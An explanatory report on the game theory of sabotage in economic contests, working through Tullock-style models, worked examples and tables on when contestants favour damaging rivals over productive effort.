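# When Sabotage Pays Better Than Productive Effort in Contests

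## Contests, productive effort and sabotage

In economics and game theory, a contest is a competition in which players spend resources to win a prize and don't get those resources back, whether they win or lose. For example, two employees may both work late for a year to win the same promotion, and the one who is passed over has still spent that time. Election campaigns, patent races, lawsuits, sports matches and wars have the same structure. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) bases its survey of the economic literature on this definition.

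A contestant can improve its chances by working on its own performance, which economists call productive effort, or by damaging a rival's, which they call sabotage. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen solely to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. This left the market open for Patterson's machines. Female satin bowerbirds judge males by the decorated bowers they build, and males often wreck each other's bowers.

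In early models of contests, contestants could choose only how hard to try. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the first economists to add sabotage were R. A. Dye in 1984 and Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, a study of firms that reward workers by comparing them with one another. A contestant that can do both has to decide how much to put into each, and sometimes sabotage is the better use of its resources.

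### The contest without sabotage

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón says that a model of a contest must specify the contestants, their possible actions, the cost of each action, the prize, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's actions into each contestant's chance of winning. In his opening example, two parties buy advertising in an election, and each party's chance of taking office equals its share of their total advertising.

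The prize, V, is what the winner gains over the loser. If the promoted employee will earn 100 more than the one who stays put, V is 100, whatever the two earned before. Write p for a contestant's chance of winning. A contestant who cares only about the average result, and not about the risk, then tries to make this as large as possible:

payoff = p × V − cost

Someone who spends 30 for an even chance at a prize of 100 has an expected payoff of 20.

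How much a contestant should spend depends on what its rival spends, so economists solve for both choices together. They predict that the contestants will behave according to a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each contestant, such that no contestant could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest contest success function is the one in Corchón's election. If y1 and y2 are the outputs of the two contestants, meaning what each has to show when the winner is chosen, then

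p1 = y1 / (y1 + y2)

and each has an even chance if neither has anything to show. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the family of rules to which this belongs in 1980, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes his model as arguably the most popular one for contests in which the winner takes everything. Other members of the family differ in decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in output raises the chance of winning.

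Suppose there is no sabotage, so that output is simply effort e, and a unit of effort costs 1. Contestant 1 receives V × e1/(e1 + e2) − e1. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by e2/(e1 + e2)², and at the best choice the value of that increase just equals the cost of the unit:

V × e2 / (e1 + e2)² = 1

Contestant 2 faces the same condition with the labels swapped, and both conditions can hold only if e1 = e2. Setting e1 = e2 = e gives V/(4e) = 1, so each contestant chooses e = V/4, which is 25 for a prize of 100.

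When both contestants spend 25, neither gains by changing its effort (the figures are this report's own calculations). Each wins half the time and has a payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. A contestant who raised its effort to 35 while its rival stayed at 25 would win 58% of the time and have a payoff of about 23. Cutting effort to 15 would give a payoff of 22.5. Both would prefer that neither spend anything, since each would still have an even chance at 100, but either could then win the whole prize with a token outlay. Together they therefore spend half the prize's value without changing the odds, and Corchón notes that identical contestants would all be better off without the contest. His general formula shows that ten identical contestants spend 9 each on a prize of 100, or 90 in all.

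The V/4 result is the benchmark for measuring any effect of sabotage, but it reflects the peculiarities of the ratio rule. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that Tullock's form has been the standard building block for forty years and that every model that starts from it shares its properties. One of them is that whenever one contestant leads, the leader's additional effort reduces what the trailing contestant gains from trying harder, which is not true of every real competition.

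### What counts as sabotage

Lazear defines sabotage as any costly action by which one worker harms another's output. The definition extends fairly easily to firms, parties and states. The cost matters because if sabotage were free, contestants would not have to decide whether to spend anything on it. For Chowdhury and Gürtler, the cost includes carrying out the act, hiding it, and being punished if caught.

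Sabotage helps the saboteur because the contestants' chances of winning add up to one. With two contestants, every percentage point the victim loses goes to the other. The payoff formula has the same form as before, but p now depends on both sides' effort and sabotage, and each contestant bears the cost of its own effort and sabotage. Under Chowdhury and Gürtler's condition for the best amount of sabotage, a contestant keeps adding sabotage until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what that unit costs, as with effort.

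Sabotage differs from punishment and spite in its motive. A saboteur expects a material benefit from a better chance of winning. People usually punish someone for breaking a norm or treating others unfairly, and often expect nothing in return. The distinction is less clear when the punisher also sets the norm. Burma's military government held the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi under house arrest around the 1990 election, in which her party took 59% of the vote. Chowdhury and Gürtler count that as sabotage, though the government treated it as punishment. Spite is the willingness to give something up to make somebody else worse off, with no material gain to oneself. It can lead to the same acts as sabotage but does not require a prize.

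Cheating and sabotage only partly overlap. An athlete who takes a banned drug to improve their own performance is cheating but not sabotaging anyone. Negative advertising can be sabotage without being cheating, since it may damage a rival legally. Some acts are both. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a claim that the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali for the heavyweight title with a banned substance on his gloves that irritated Ali's eyes.

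### Three ways to model the damage

Amegashie (2013), in an overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, sorts the models by whether the saboteur targets the rival's output, the rival's cost of producing it, or the value the rival places on winning.

Most models subtract sabotage directly from output. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020), on promotion in hierarchies, sets a contestant's effective effort equal to its own effort minus the rival's sabotage, with a floor of zero. In an appendix, Amegashie analyzes a version with two identical contestants in which luck also affects output and the higher output wins. A unit of sabotage costs as much as a unit of effort. The contestants' effort and sabotage add up to the same total as their effort would if sabotage were impossible, so every unit of sabotage displaces a unit of productive effort, an effect economists call crowding out.

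An example worked out for this report shows how much sabotage can reduce output. Suppose each contestant would put in 25 units of effort if sabotage were impossible, but now puts 10 of those units into sabotage. Each then makes 15 units of productive effort and loses 10 to the other's sabotage, so each contestant's output falls from 25 to 5, and neither is any likelier to win. Amegashie's model does not determine how much of the total goes to sabotage. A unit of either activity costs the same and changes the gap between the two outputs by the same amount, so the contestants have no reason to prefer one mix to another. A slight difference in cost or effect would be enough to lead them to favor one activity over the other.

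Sabotage can also raise a rival's cost of producing output instead of reducing the output directly. *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) used this form in a laboratory experiment with three players. Each player first chose how heavily to sabotage each of the others. The total sabotage a player received multiplied that player's cost per unit of effort. All three players saw these totals before choosing their efforts under the ratio rule.

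Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants let us calculate what such an attack is worth. Suppose one contestant in the benchmark contest, with a prize of 100, doubles the other's unit cost from 1 to 2. The victim cuts its effort from 25 units to about 11. The saboteur cuts its own to about 22 and still wins two times in three. Its payoff before the cost of the sabotage rises from 25 to about 44, so the attack is worth making if it costs less than about 19.

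The remaining method is to make the rival want the prize less. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) studies an indirect version of this in a knockout contest with four players. A contestant can help the weaker player in the other semi-final by raising that player's value for winning, which makes it harder for the stronger one to reach the final. The paper compares this with the 2004 American presidential election, when some traditional Republican donors also gave money to the independent candidate Ralph Nader to draw votes from the Democrat, John Kerry.

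Amegashie and Runkel also show that a change in a contestant's cost is equivalent to a change in its value for the prize. Suppose a contestant's effort costs 2 per unit and it values the prize at 100. Its payoff is 100p − 2e, where p is its probability of winning and e is its effort. This is twice 50p − e, the payoff of a contestant whose effort costs 1 per unit and who values the prize at 50. Doubling a payoff doesn't change which choice maximizes it, so the two contestants behave identically. Doubling a rival's costs through sabotage therefore has the same effect as halving the rival's value for the prize.

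### Three meanings of "sabotage dominates"

The claim that sabotage beats productive effort can mean at least three things:

1. Some sabotage is worth doing. The first unit raises a contestant's expected winnings by more than it costs.
2. Contestants spend more on sabotage than on productive effort.
3. Every further unit of prize goes into sabotage and none into effort. When the prize grows, contestants sabotage more and work no harder.

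Writers on contests do not always keep these meanings apart. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) uses "dominates" for a group in which sabotage outweighs constructive effort after adjusting both for effectiveness. This is close to the second meaning, but it compares the activities' effects, not their costs.

*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) models two contestants who first choose how much to sabotage each other, which raises the other's cost of effort, and then choose their productive efforts. When the prize is small, they do not sabotage. Once the prize passes a threshold, productive effort stops growing, and further increases in the prize lead only to more sabotage.

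A small example worked for this report, with the same structure, shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit of effort initially costs 1, and each unit of sabotage costs 1 and raises the rival's unit cost of effort by 1. If both contestants end up with a unit cost of c, each makes V/(4c) units of effort, where V is the prize. One more unit of sabotage is also worth V/(4c) to the contestant who adds it, so both keep adding sabotage until V/(4c) falls to 1. Sabotage therefore starts once the prize exceeds 4. Above that level, each contestant makes one unit of effort, however large the prize, and V/4 − 1 units of sabotage.

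When two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and both can sabotage, each spends 24 on sabotage and then 25 on a single unit of effort, which the other's sabotage has made 25 times as expensive. Without sabotage, each would have produced 25 units of effort for the same 25. Sabotage cuts each contestant's payoff from 25 to 1. If only one of them could sabotage, it would buy between 11 and 12 units of sabotage and raise its payoff from 25 to about 74, after paying for them.

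In this example, raising the prize above 4 increases sabotage but not productive effort. Contestants still never spend more on sabotage than on effort, because sabotage makes effort more expensive. In Lazear's model, by contrast, effort and sabotage both rise with the prize, as Amegashie's overview explains, so contestants can spend heavily on sabotage and still work harder as the prize grows. An act of sabotage therefore shows only that someone thought some sabotage worth doing. To find out which activity got more money, we need spending figures for both, and to find out where additional money goes, we need those figures at several prize sizes.

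Whether sabotage dominates in any of these senses depends on several conditions. The first is how much effort it takes to remove a unit of a rival's output, compared with adding a unit of one's own. Harbring and colleagues remark that sabotage is often the easier of the two, but this varies enormously between contests. The second is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Sabotage*, a chapter of their book on contests, warn that contests whose outcomes are very sensitive to effort may create a strong incentive to sabotage. The third is the number of rivals. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because an attack on one rival also benefits all the others, who contribute nothing to it. It also matters whether the prize loses value when sabotage destroys output, who is ahead, whether the victim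 can retaliate, and whether contestants care only about their own winnings or also value a rival's loss in itself.

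## The cost of building compared with the cost of destroying

A contestant choosing between effort and sabotage has to compare how much the last unit of money spent on each adds to its chance of winning. If the last unit spent on effort added 0.4 percentage points and the last unit spent on sabotage added 0.6, moving one unit from effort to sabotage would raise the contestant's chance by about 0.2 points at no extra cost. It should keep moving money until both uses add the same amount. It usually reaches that point while still spending some money on effort, because each further act of sabotage tends to do less than the one before.

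In symbols, Chowdhury and Gürtler's condition for the best amount of sabotage is

∂p/∂s × V = ∂C/∂s

Here ∂p/∂s is the increase in the chance of winning from a little more sabotage, with everything else unchanged, and ∂C/∂s is what that extra sabotage costs. They assume that the best plan includes at least some sabotage and that the payoff has a single peak. If a unit of effort always costs c_e and a unit of sabotage always costs c_s, this condition and the matching one for effort combine into

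(∂p/∂e) / c_e = (∂p/∂s) / c_s = 1/V

Each fraction is how much one more unit of money raises the chance of winning. When the prize is 100, a contestant should stop spending on either activity once another unit adds less than one percentage point. If the first unit spent on sabotage adds less than that, the contestant should not sabotage at all.

In this condition, the prize affects effort and sabotage equally, so a larger prize justifies more of each. It can still change the mix, because the returns to each may diminish at different rates.

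The organizer of a contest can often change c_s. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey describes Lazear's proposal that firms place competing employees in different locations, where it is harder to interfere with one another's work. It also describes Curry and Mongrain's model of cheating, in which the organizer takes the prize from a winner caught cheating and gives it to another contestant. This raises the cost of cheating, because a contestant who cheats risks missing a prize they could have received by staying honest.

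### The one-per-cent rule

Under the ratio form, the chances of winning depend only on the ratio y1/y2. Hausken (2016) makes this property an axiom in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, so scaling both contestants' outputs by the same proportion leaves their chances unchanged. Raising one's own output by 1% therefore has almost the same effect on the chances of winning as cutting the rival's by 1%.

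Suppose both contestants have an output of 100. If contestant 1 raises its output to 101, its chance of winning is 101/201, or 50.249%. If it instead cuts the rival's output to 99, its chance is 100/199, or 50.251%. The difference grows with larger changes. Raising its own output by half gives contestant 1 a 60% chance, while halving the rival's gives it 67%, the same as doubling its own. Destroying nine-tenths of the rival's output raises its chance of winning as much as a tenfold increase in its own output.

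Under the simple ratio rule, raising one's own output by 1% or cutting the rival's by 1% increases the chance of winning, p, by about p × (1 − p) percentage points. That is 0.25 points in an even contest and 0.09 points for a contestant with a 90% chance. Being far ahead or far behind reduces the value of both by the same factor, so the choice between them depends only on which costs less.

The cost of cutting a rival's output by 1% depends on how the damage works. Suppose a saboteur has 100 units of output, its rival has 1,000, and output can only be destroyed unit by unit. Adding 1% to its own output takes the saboteur one unit, but removing 1% of the rival's takes ten. Sabotage is then cheaper only if destroying a unit costs less than a tenth as much as making one. For the rival, sabotage is cheaper as long as destroying a unit costs less than ten times as much as making one. Other kinds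 of damage remove a share of the rival's output, whatever its size. A rumour that drives away one customer in ten costs about the same to spread about a large shop as about a small one, so being larger doesn't protect the rival.

### A model with both activities

The following model is this report's own calculation. It has two identical contestants, the simple ratio rule, and damage that removes a share of output. Contestant 1's output is

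y1 = e1^a / (1 + s2)^b

where e1 is its own effort and s2 is the other's sabotage. Contestant 2's output has the same form. If nobody sabotages, the divisor is 1 and output is undamaged. The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to effort: 1% more effort yields about a% more output. The exponent b does the same for sabotage. If b is 0.5, three units of sabotage halve the victim's output, and it takes fifteen to halve it twice, so each unit does less than the one before.

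Dividing one output by the other gives

y1/y2 = [e1^a × (1 + s1)^b] / [e2^a × (1 + s2)^b]

Contestant 1's sabotage appears in the numerator, next to its effort. Under the ratio form, halving the rival's output has the same effect on the chance of winning as doubling the contestant's own output.

The one-per-cent rule now gives the answer quickly. In an even contest, improving the ratio by 1% is worth a quarter of 1% of the prize. Raising effort by 1% improves the ratio by a% and costs 1% of what the contestant already spends on effort. The contestant should therefore raise its effort until that spending, c_e × e, equals aV/4. Applying the same reasoning to 1 + s gives c_s × (1 + s) = bV/4. The two results are

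e = aV / (4c_e)

1 + s = bV / (4c_s)

With a prize of 100, unit costs of 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, each contestant puts in 25 units of effort and 11.5 units of sabotage. Each contestant's output is 25 divided by the square root of 12.5, or 7.07, compared with 25 if neither could sabotage. Each still wins half the time but spends 11.5 more, so its payoff falls from 25 to 13.5.

Effort is 25 whether or not sabotage is possible, so sabotage does not crowd out effort here, unlike in Amegashie's model, where damage is subtracted. The loss of output comes entirely from the damage.

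### What cheaper sabotage changes

The table keeps everything in the example fixed except the unit cost of sabotage. Effort stays at 25 throughout.

| Unit cost of sabotage | Units of sabotage | Spending on sabotage | Output of each contestant | Payoff of each contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.07 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
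| 0.1 | 124 | 12.4 | 2.24 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 1,249 | 12.5 | 0.71 | 12.5 |

Sabotage starts only when the prize exceeds 4c_s/b. In this example, the prize has to exceed 8 when a unit of sabotage costs 1, and 4 when it costs 0.5. Once sabotage has started, making it cheaper greatly increases the damage but barely raises spending. When the unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5, each contestant buys more than twice as much sabotage but spends only 0.5 more on it, and each contestant's output falls from 7.07 to 5. Even if sabotage became almost free, each contestant would spend at most 12.5 on it, half of what it spends on effort.

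Sabotage takes more money than effort only if bV/4 − c_s is greater than aV/4, which means that

(b − a) × V > 4c_s

If b is no larger than a, contestants won't spend more on sabotage than on effort, however low the cost of sabotage. If the exponents are swapped, so that a = 0.5 and b = 1, and unit costs are 1, each contestant spends 12.5 on effort and 24 on sabotage. Output is then 0.14, compared with 3.54 without sabotage. The unit cost c_s determines whether anyone sabotages and how much is destroyed, but which activity gets more of the money depends on how strongly output responds to each.

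The exponents also determine whether a larger prize raises or lowers output. Once sabotage has started, each additional unit of prize adds a/4 units of effort and b/4 units of sabotage. Both keep growing, unlike in Amegashie's model, where sabotage raises a rival's costs. Quadrupling the prize from 100 to 400 doubles output from 7.07 to 14.1 when a = 1 and b = 0.5, but halves it from 0.14 to 0.07 when a = 0.5 and b = 1. In the second case, an employer who raises the bonus gets more effort but less output.

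Some evidence from sport suggests that competitors sabotage more when the penalty is lower. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a study by Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter of the 2007 and 2009 judo world championships. Judo penalizes certain tactics that serve only to hinder an opponent's attack, and the researchers counted these as sabotage. By the second championship, a new rule let each competitor use such a tactic once without a penalty, and the total number of these acts rose. The model predicts this increase, but the study compares only two tournaments, and a count of acts doesn't measure how much of their energy competitors gave to sabotage. In the table above, the number of acts more than doubles between the third and fourth rows while spending hardly changes.

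If the unit cost of sabotage falls from 1 to 0.5 for both contestants, each one's payoff falls slightly, from 13.5 to 13. If it falls for only one of them, that contestant wins about 59% of the time and its payoff rises to about 22.7, while the other's falls to about 6. Each contestant therefore wants a lower cost of sabotage for itself, even though neither would benefit if both had it.

### Contests with several activities

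Economists have studied contests with several activities, though not always with sabotage in mind. In *Multi-activity contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008) model two rivals who can each improve their own performance in several ways. For example, firms that want a government contract can become more efficient, lobby officials, or do both. Performance is the product of all the activities, each raised to its own exponent, so every contestant uses every activity, because skipping any one would reduce performance to zero.

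Arbatskaya and Mialon find that equal rivals spend a quarter of the prize times an activity's exponent on that activity, whatever a unit of it costs. The worked model has the same property, with 1 + s as the second activity. Arbatskaya and Mialon distinguish their model from models of sabotage, but under the ratio form, when damage removes a share of output, the two differ only in the 1 in 1 + s. Because of that 1, a contestant that does no sabotage still has its output, so the worked model has a threshold that theirs lacks.

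They also show that a contest between equal rivals has no equilibrium in fixed spending plans if the exponents add up to more than 2. At 2, the rivals together spend the whole prize. Above 2, each would lose money on average and would do better to quit. The exponents in the worked examples add up to 1.5.

Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that equal rivals would both gain from a ban on one of the activities, but each has a reason to break the ban if the activity's unit cost is low enough. In the worked model with unit costs of 1, each contestant has a payoff of 25 if neither sabotages and 13.5 if both do. If one keeps to the ban and still puts in 25 units of effort, the other can raise its payoff to about 43 by sabotaging. Under Arbatskaya and Mialon's formula, a contestant in this model breaks a complete ban on sabotage when the unit cost of sabotage is below 12.5, the same cost at which sabotage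 first appears in the table. Any sabotage worth doing without a ban is therefore also worth doing in breach of one, unless the ban comes with a penalty.

They also find, less intuitively, that when one contestant is stronger, banning an activity that was making the contest more even reduces the total effort that goes into the others. In the earlier unequal contest, where productive effort costs contestant 1 one per unit and contestant 2 two, they put in about 33 units together without sabotage. If both can also sabotage, at a cost of 4 per unit for contestant 1 and 1 for contestant 2, the contest becomes even because the weaker producer is the better saboteur, and total productive effort rises to 37.5 units.

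The additional effort contestants make when sabotage is allowed would be a poor argument against banning it. In the same example, total output falls from 33 to 14 because the contestants destroy far more than that effort creates. Arbatskaya and Mialon could treat more effort as a benefit because none of the activities in their model damages anyone's work.

Hausken objects to the assumption that a contestant who neglects one activity must fail. An election campaign can win without negative advertising or without volunteers knocking on doors. In his model the effects of the activities add up, and contestants sometimes abandon one. In one example, two contestants compete for a prize of 10, and each has one activity with constant returns and another with diminishing returns. All unit costs are 1, except that contestant 1's cost for the constant-returns activity varies. Both contestants use both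 activities as long as that cost is between 0.44 and 1.55. Above 1.55, contestant 1 drops that activity. Below 0.44, contestant 2 drops its own version of the activity because it can no longer compete there.

Hausken also says that if two activities have the same exponent, a contestant should use only the cheaper one. This is correct when returns are constant, because the two activities are then interchangeable, but not when returns diminish. If output from each activity is the square root of the amount spent on it, two units of money in one activity yield 1.41, while one unit in each yields a total of 2. Even if one activity costs twice as much as the other, a contestant gains by putting some money into the more expensive one. So a contestant may reasonably use some sabotage even if effort is cheaper overall, provided that the first few acts of sabotage do the most harm.

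The two models also have opposite implications for waste. Arbatskaya and Mialon find that an additional activity makes equal rivals spend more in total, while Hausken finds that they spend less. In Hausken's example with all costs equal to 1, his formulas imply that each contestant spends 2.25, compared with 2.5 if it had only the constant-returns activity. The additional activity is a cheaper way to gain the same advantage, so it replaces some of the other spending. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, the additional activity multiplies the effect of the other activities, so rivals add it to what they already spend. Sabotage that destroys a share of a rival's output fits their model, because it raises the value of every unit of a contestant's own effort relative to the rival's.

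### What the example takes for granted

Several of the worked model's assumptions need not hold in real contests, including the assumption that damage removes a share of output. Liu, Lu, Riyanto and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, also let sabotage scale output down, and they defend the implication that nobody can win by sabotage alone. *Nice guys don't always finish last* instead subtracts the damage from output. In its model, each additional unit of sabotage costs more than the last, starting from zero, so some sabotage is worthwhile however small the prize.

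When sabotage subtracts from a rival's output, a larger prize can raise effort alone, whereas in the model with proportional damage it also raises sabotage. Suppose, in this report's own example, that effort costs 1 per unit, the prize is 100, and s units of sabotage cost s²/4 in total. Equal contestants sabotage until destroying another unit of output costs as much as making one, which happens at 2 units. Each puts in 27 units of effort instead of 25 to make up for the damage, so output stays at 25. If the prize doubles to 200, effort rises to 52 and sabotage remains at 2.

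The model also has only two contestants. With more, an attack on one rival helps all the others too, as Konrad argued, which weakens the case for sabotage. By the one-per-cent rule, a 1% rise in one's own output among n equal contestants is worth n − 1 times as much as a 1% cut in a single rival's output. That is twice as much with three contestants and nine times as much with ten. Sabotage that hits every rival at once keeps its full value, however many there are. This fits an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, in which each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output and the number of contestants did not affect how much they sabotaged.

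Both contestants in the model choose effort and sabotage at the same time. In a later paper, *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012) let rivals choose their long-term activities first, see each other's choices, and then choose their short-term ones. Total spending is always lower than when they choose everything at once. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel in which contestants choose whether to help or sabotage each other before choosing their efforts. A contestant may help its opponent because a lopsided contest is less intense and takes less effort.

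The prize in the worked model is also fixed in advance. *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* studies two unequal contestants who first choose how large a prize to aim for, where a more ambitious target raises the unit cost of effort. Effort and sabotage have constant unit costs, as in the worked model, yet the paper finds that the contestants never sabotage each other.

The one-per-cent rule depends on the assumption that the ratio of the outputs decides the contest. If the difference between them decided it instead, destroying ten units of a rival's output would be worth as much as adding ten to one's own, whether the rival had twenty units or a thousand.

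## How the rule for choosing the winner changes the incentive

Under the simple ratio rule, a contestant with 60 units of output has a 60% chance against a rival with 40. Real contests differ in how much they reward a lead of that size. The faster of two sprinters nearly always wins the race, while a hiring committee quite often picks the weaker of two candidates. Economists allow for this by raising each output to a power r, which measures the decisiveness of the contest:

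p1 = y1^r / (y1^r + y2^r)

If r is 0, both outputs count as 1, so each side has an even chance whatever it produces. If r is 1, the formula is the simple ratio rule. With outputs of 60 and 40, the leader's chance is 55% when r is 0.5, 69% when r is 2 and 98% when r is 10. As r grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%.

### Decisiveness and the start of sabotage

Raising one's own output by 1%, or cutting the rival's by 1%, now improves the chance of winning by about r × p × (1 − p) percentage points. Decisiveness therefore multiplies the value of both activities by the same factor. In the worked model of the previous section, where sabotage removes a share of the rival's output, the two results become

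e = raV / (4c_e)

1 + s = rbV / (4c_s)

Sabotage starts once the prize exceeds 4c_s/(rb). With b = 0.5 and a unit cost c_s of 1, that threshold is 16 when r is 0.5 and 8 when r is 1. Two contestants competing for a prize of 10 would therefore sabotage each other under the more decisive rule (r = 1) but not under the less decisive one (r = 0.5).

The table shows what happens when the prize is 100, a is 1, b is 0.5 and both unit costs are 1 (worked here).

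| Decisiveness r | Effort | Sabotage | Sabotage as a share of spending | Output of each contestant | Payoff of each contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 or less | 2 or less | 0 | 0% | 2 or less | 48 or more |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.1 | 25% | 3.5 | 41.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.25 | 30% | 5 | 32.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 11.5 | 32% | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 1.3 | 32.5 | 15.25 | 32% | 8.1 | 2.3 |

As r rises, sabotage's share of spending increases quickly at first and then levels off just below b/(a + b), which is one third here. A more decisive rule can bring sabotage into a contest that had none, but it can't make contestants spend more on sabotage than on productive effort unless b is greater than a. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that contestants are more inclined to sabotage when it strongly affects their chance of winning. In this model, the same sensitivity also makes them work harder. An organizer who raises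 r from 0.5 to 1 doubles the effort but gets only about 40% more output, because the contestants destroy a larger share of what is produced.

The table ends at 1.3 because the formulas stop working at slightly higher values of r. At r = 1.5 they give 37.5 units of effort and 17.75 of sabotage. Each contestant would spend 55.25 for an even chance at 100, so either would do better to quit. But if one quits, the other can win by spending very little, and the first would then do better to re-enter. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Contestants instead choose their spending at random from a range, which is a mixed strategy.

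The pure-strategy equilibrium fails once r(a + b) exceeds about 2, which is Arbatskaya and Mialon's limit extended to include decisiveness, r. The contest in the table would keep this equilibrium up to r = 2 if only effort were possible, but loses it at about r = 1.36 when contestants can also sabotage, because each then has a second way to compete for the same prize.

### Luck and the gap between outputs

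In the difference form, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two outputs, y1 − y2. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this form with the ratio form in 1989, using an S-shaped curve in which each extra unit of lead counts for less as the lead grows. If such a curve gives a contestant who leads by 10 units a 73% chance of winning, the chance is the same whether the outputs are 20 and 10 or 1,010 and 1,000. Under the simple ratio rule, it would be 67% in the first case and 50.2% in the second. Amegashie also mentions a version that Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale studied in 2000, in which the chance rises in a straight line with the gap.

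The usual justification for the difference form is that judges see output mixed with luck. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen modelled promotions this way in 1981, and Lazear's work on sabotage built on it. Each worker's measured output is

q1 = e1 − s2 + luck1

and the firm promotes whoever has the higher q. Worker 1 wins if their lead in e − s is greater than worker 2's advantage in luck. The probability of that depends only on the size of the lead.

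Luck can also multiply output. Amegashie notes that if contestant 1's measured output is (e1 − s2) × luck1, and luck follows an exponential distribution, the same procedure gives the simple ratio rule. Which form suits a contest therefore depends partly on whether luck adds to output or multiplies it. A fluke order adds the same amount to any salesperson's total, while a good year in a salesperson's territory multiplies whatever they would have sold.

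Amegashie's appendix model, in which each unit of sabotage displaces a unit of effort, uses luck that adds to output. The gap between the contestants, leaving luck aside, is

(e1 − s2) − (e2 − s1) = (e1 + s1) − (e2 + s2)

The right-hand side contains only each contestant's total activity. Cost also depends only on that total, through a function C(e + s) that rises faster and faster. If f(0) is the amount by which a one-unit lead raises the chance of winning in an even contest, the best choice of effort satisfies

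f(0) × V = C′(e + s)

where C′ is the cost of one more unit of activity. The best choice of sabotage satisfies exactly the same equation, which is why the model leaves the split open. If sabotage is impossible, effort alone has to satisfy the equation, so the total is the same.

The S-shaped curve above has f(0) = 0.025. If the prize is 100 and x units of activity cost x²/20 (figures chosen here), each contestant chooses 25 units in total, for a payoff of 18.75. As in the first section's example, output falls from 25 to 5 if each contestant puts 10 of those units into sabotage, and it falls to zero if each puts in 12.5.

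f(0) has the same role as r in the ratio form. When luck matters less, f(0) is larger, so a small lead raises the chance of winning by more, and total activity rises.

### Separate costs for effort and sabotage

Sabotage displaces effort in Amegashie's model because both draw on one pool of time or energy. The displacement disappears if the two have separate costs. Suppose that e units of effort cost c_e × e²/2, that s units of sabotage cost c_s × s²/2, and that each unit of sabotage destroys k units of the rival's output. Here c_e and c_s set how steeply costs rise. In this version, worked here, the best choices satisfy

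c_e × e = f(0) × V

c_s × s = k × f(0) × V

The first equation contains nothing about sabotage, so contestants work exactly as hard as they would without it. Dividing spending on sabotage by spending on effort gives

k² × c_e / c_s

In this model, a bigger prize or a smaller role for luck increases productive effort and sabotage in the same proportion, and any prize, however small, leads to some sabotage.

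With f(0) × V = 2.5, c_e = 0.1, c_s = 0.4 and k = 1, each contestant puts in 25 units of effort at a cost of 31.25 and 6.25 units of sabotage at a cost of about 7.8. Sabotage costs a quarter as much as effort and destroys a quarter of what the rival produces. These two fractions are always equal, because the cost ratio and the damage ratio ks/e both equal k²c_e/c_s. So a contestant spends more on sabotage than on effort only if the damage exceeds the rival's whole output. Output would then be negative, which is not meaningful in this model.

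That exact match depends on the two cost curves having the same shape. If the cost of effort rose with the cube of e and the cost of sabotage with the square of s, contestants would spend more on sabotage than on effort once sabotage destroyed over two-thirds of output. The result still differs greatly from the previous section, where damage removed a share of the remaining output, so output never reached zero. In one example there, contestants spent 24 on sabotage and 12.5 on effort.

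Whether sabotage reduces effort depends on how it harms the rival. In *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts*, Minchuk studies contests in which people spend money to win a favor such as a government licence. One form of sabotage lowers the rival's chance of winning, and the other raises the rival's cost per unit of effort. Only the second form changes how much effort the contestants make, and Minchuk concludes that an organizer who can monitor sabotage needs to monitor only that form. This is sound advice for an official who gains from the contestants' spending. But an employer needs output as well as effort, and sabotage that directly damages a rival's work reduces output even when everybody works just as hard.

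### Whether the leader or the trailing contestant gains more

The choice of form also determines which contestant finds sabotage more attractive. Under the simple ratio rule, one more unit of contestant i's own output raises its chance of winning by y_j/(y_i + y_j)², where j is the rival. Destroying one unit of j's output raises it by y_i/(y_i + y_j)². If a unit of output costs c_e to make and c_s to destroy, sabotage is the better use of money when

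y_i / c_s > y_j / c_e

Suppose the outputs are 60 and 30, and making or destroying a unit costs 1. Making another unit raises the leader's chance of winning by about 0.37 percentage points, while destroying one of the rival's raises it by about 0.74, so the leader gains twice as much from sabotage as from effort. The figures are reversed for the trailing contestant.

The difference form removes this asymmetry when sabotage destroys a fixed number of units. If sabotage instead destroys a percentage of the rival's output, still under this form, the trailing contestant has the advantage because the leader has more output to lose. The table gives the cost below which sabotage beats effort in each case, calculated for this report using the same outputs of 60 and 30 and a cost of 1 for making a unit.

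| Contest success function | What the attack removes | Sabotage is better for the leader if | Sabotage is better for the trailing contestant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | A unit | it costs less than 2 | it costs less than 0.5 |
| Ratio form | 1% of output | it costs less than 0.6 | it costs less than 0.3 |
| Difference form | A unit | it costs less than 1 | it costs less than 1 |
| Difference form | 1% of output | it costs less than 0.3 | it costs less than 0.6 |

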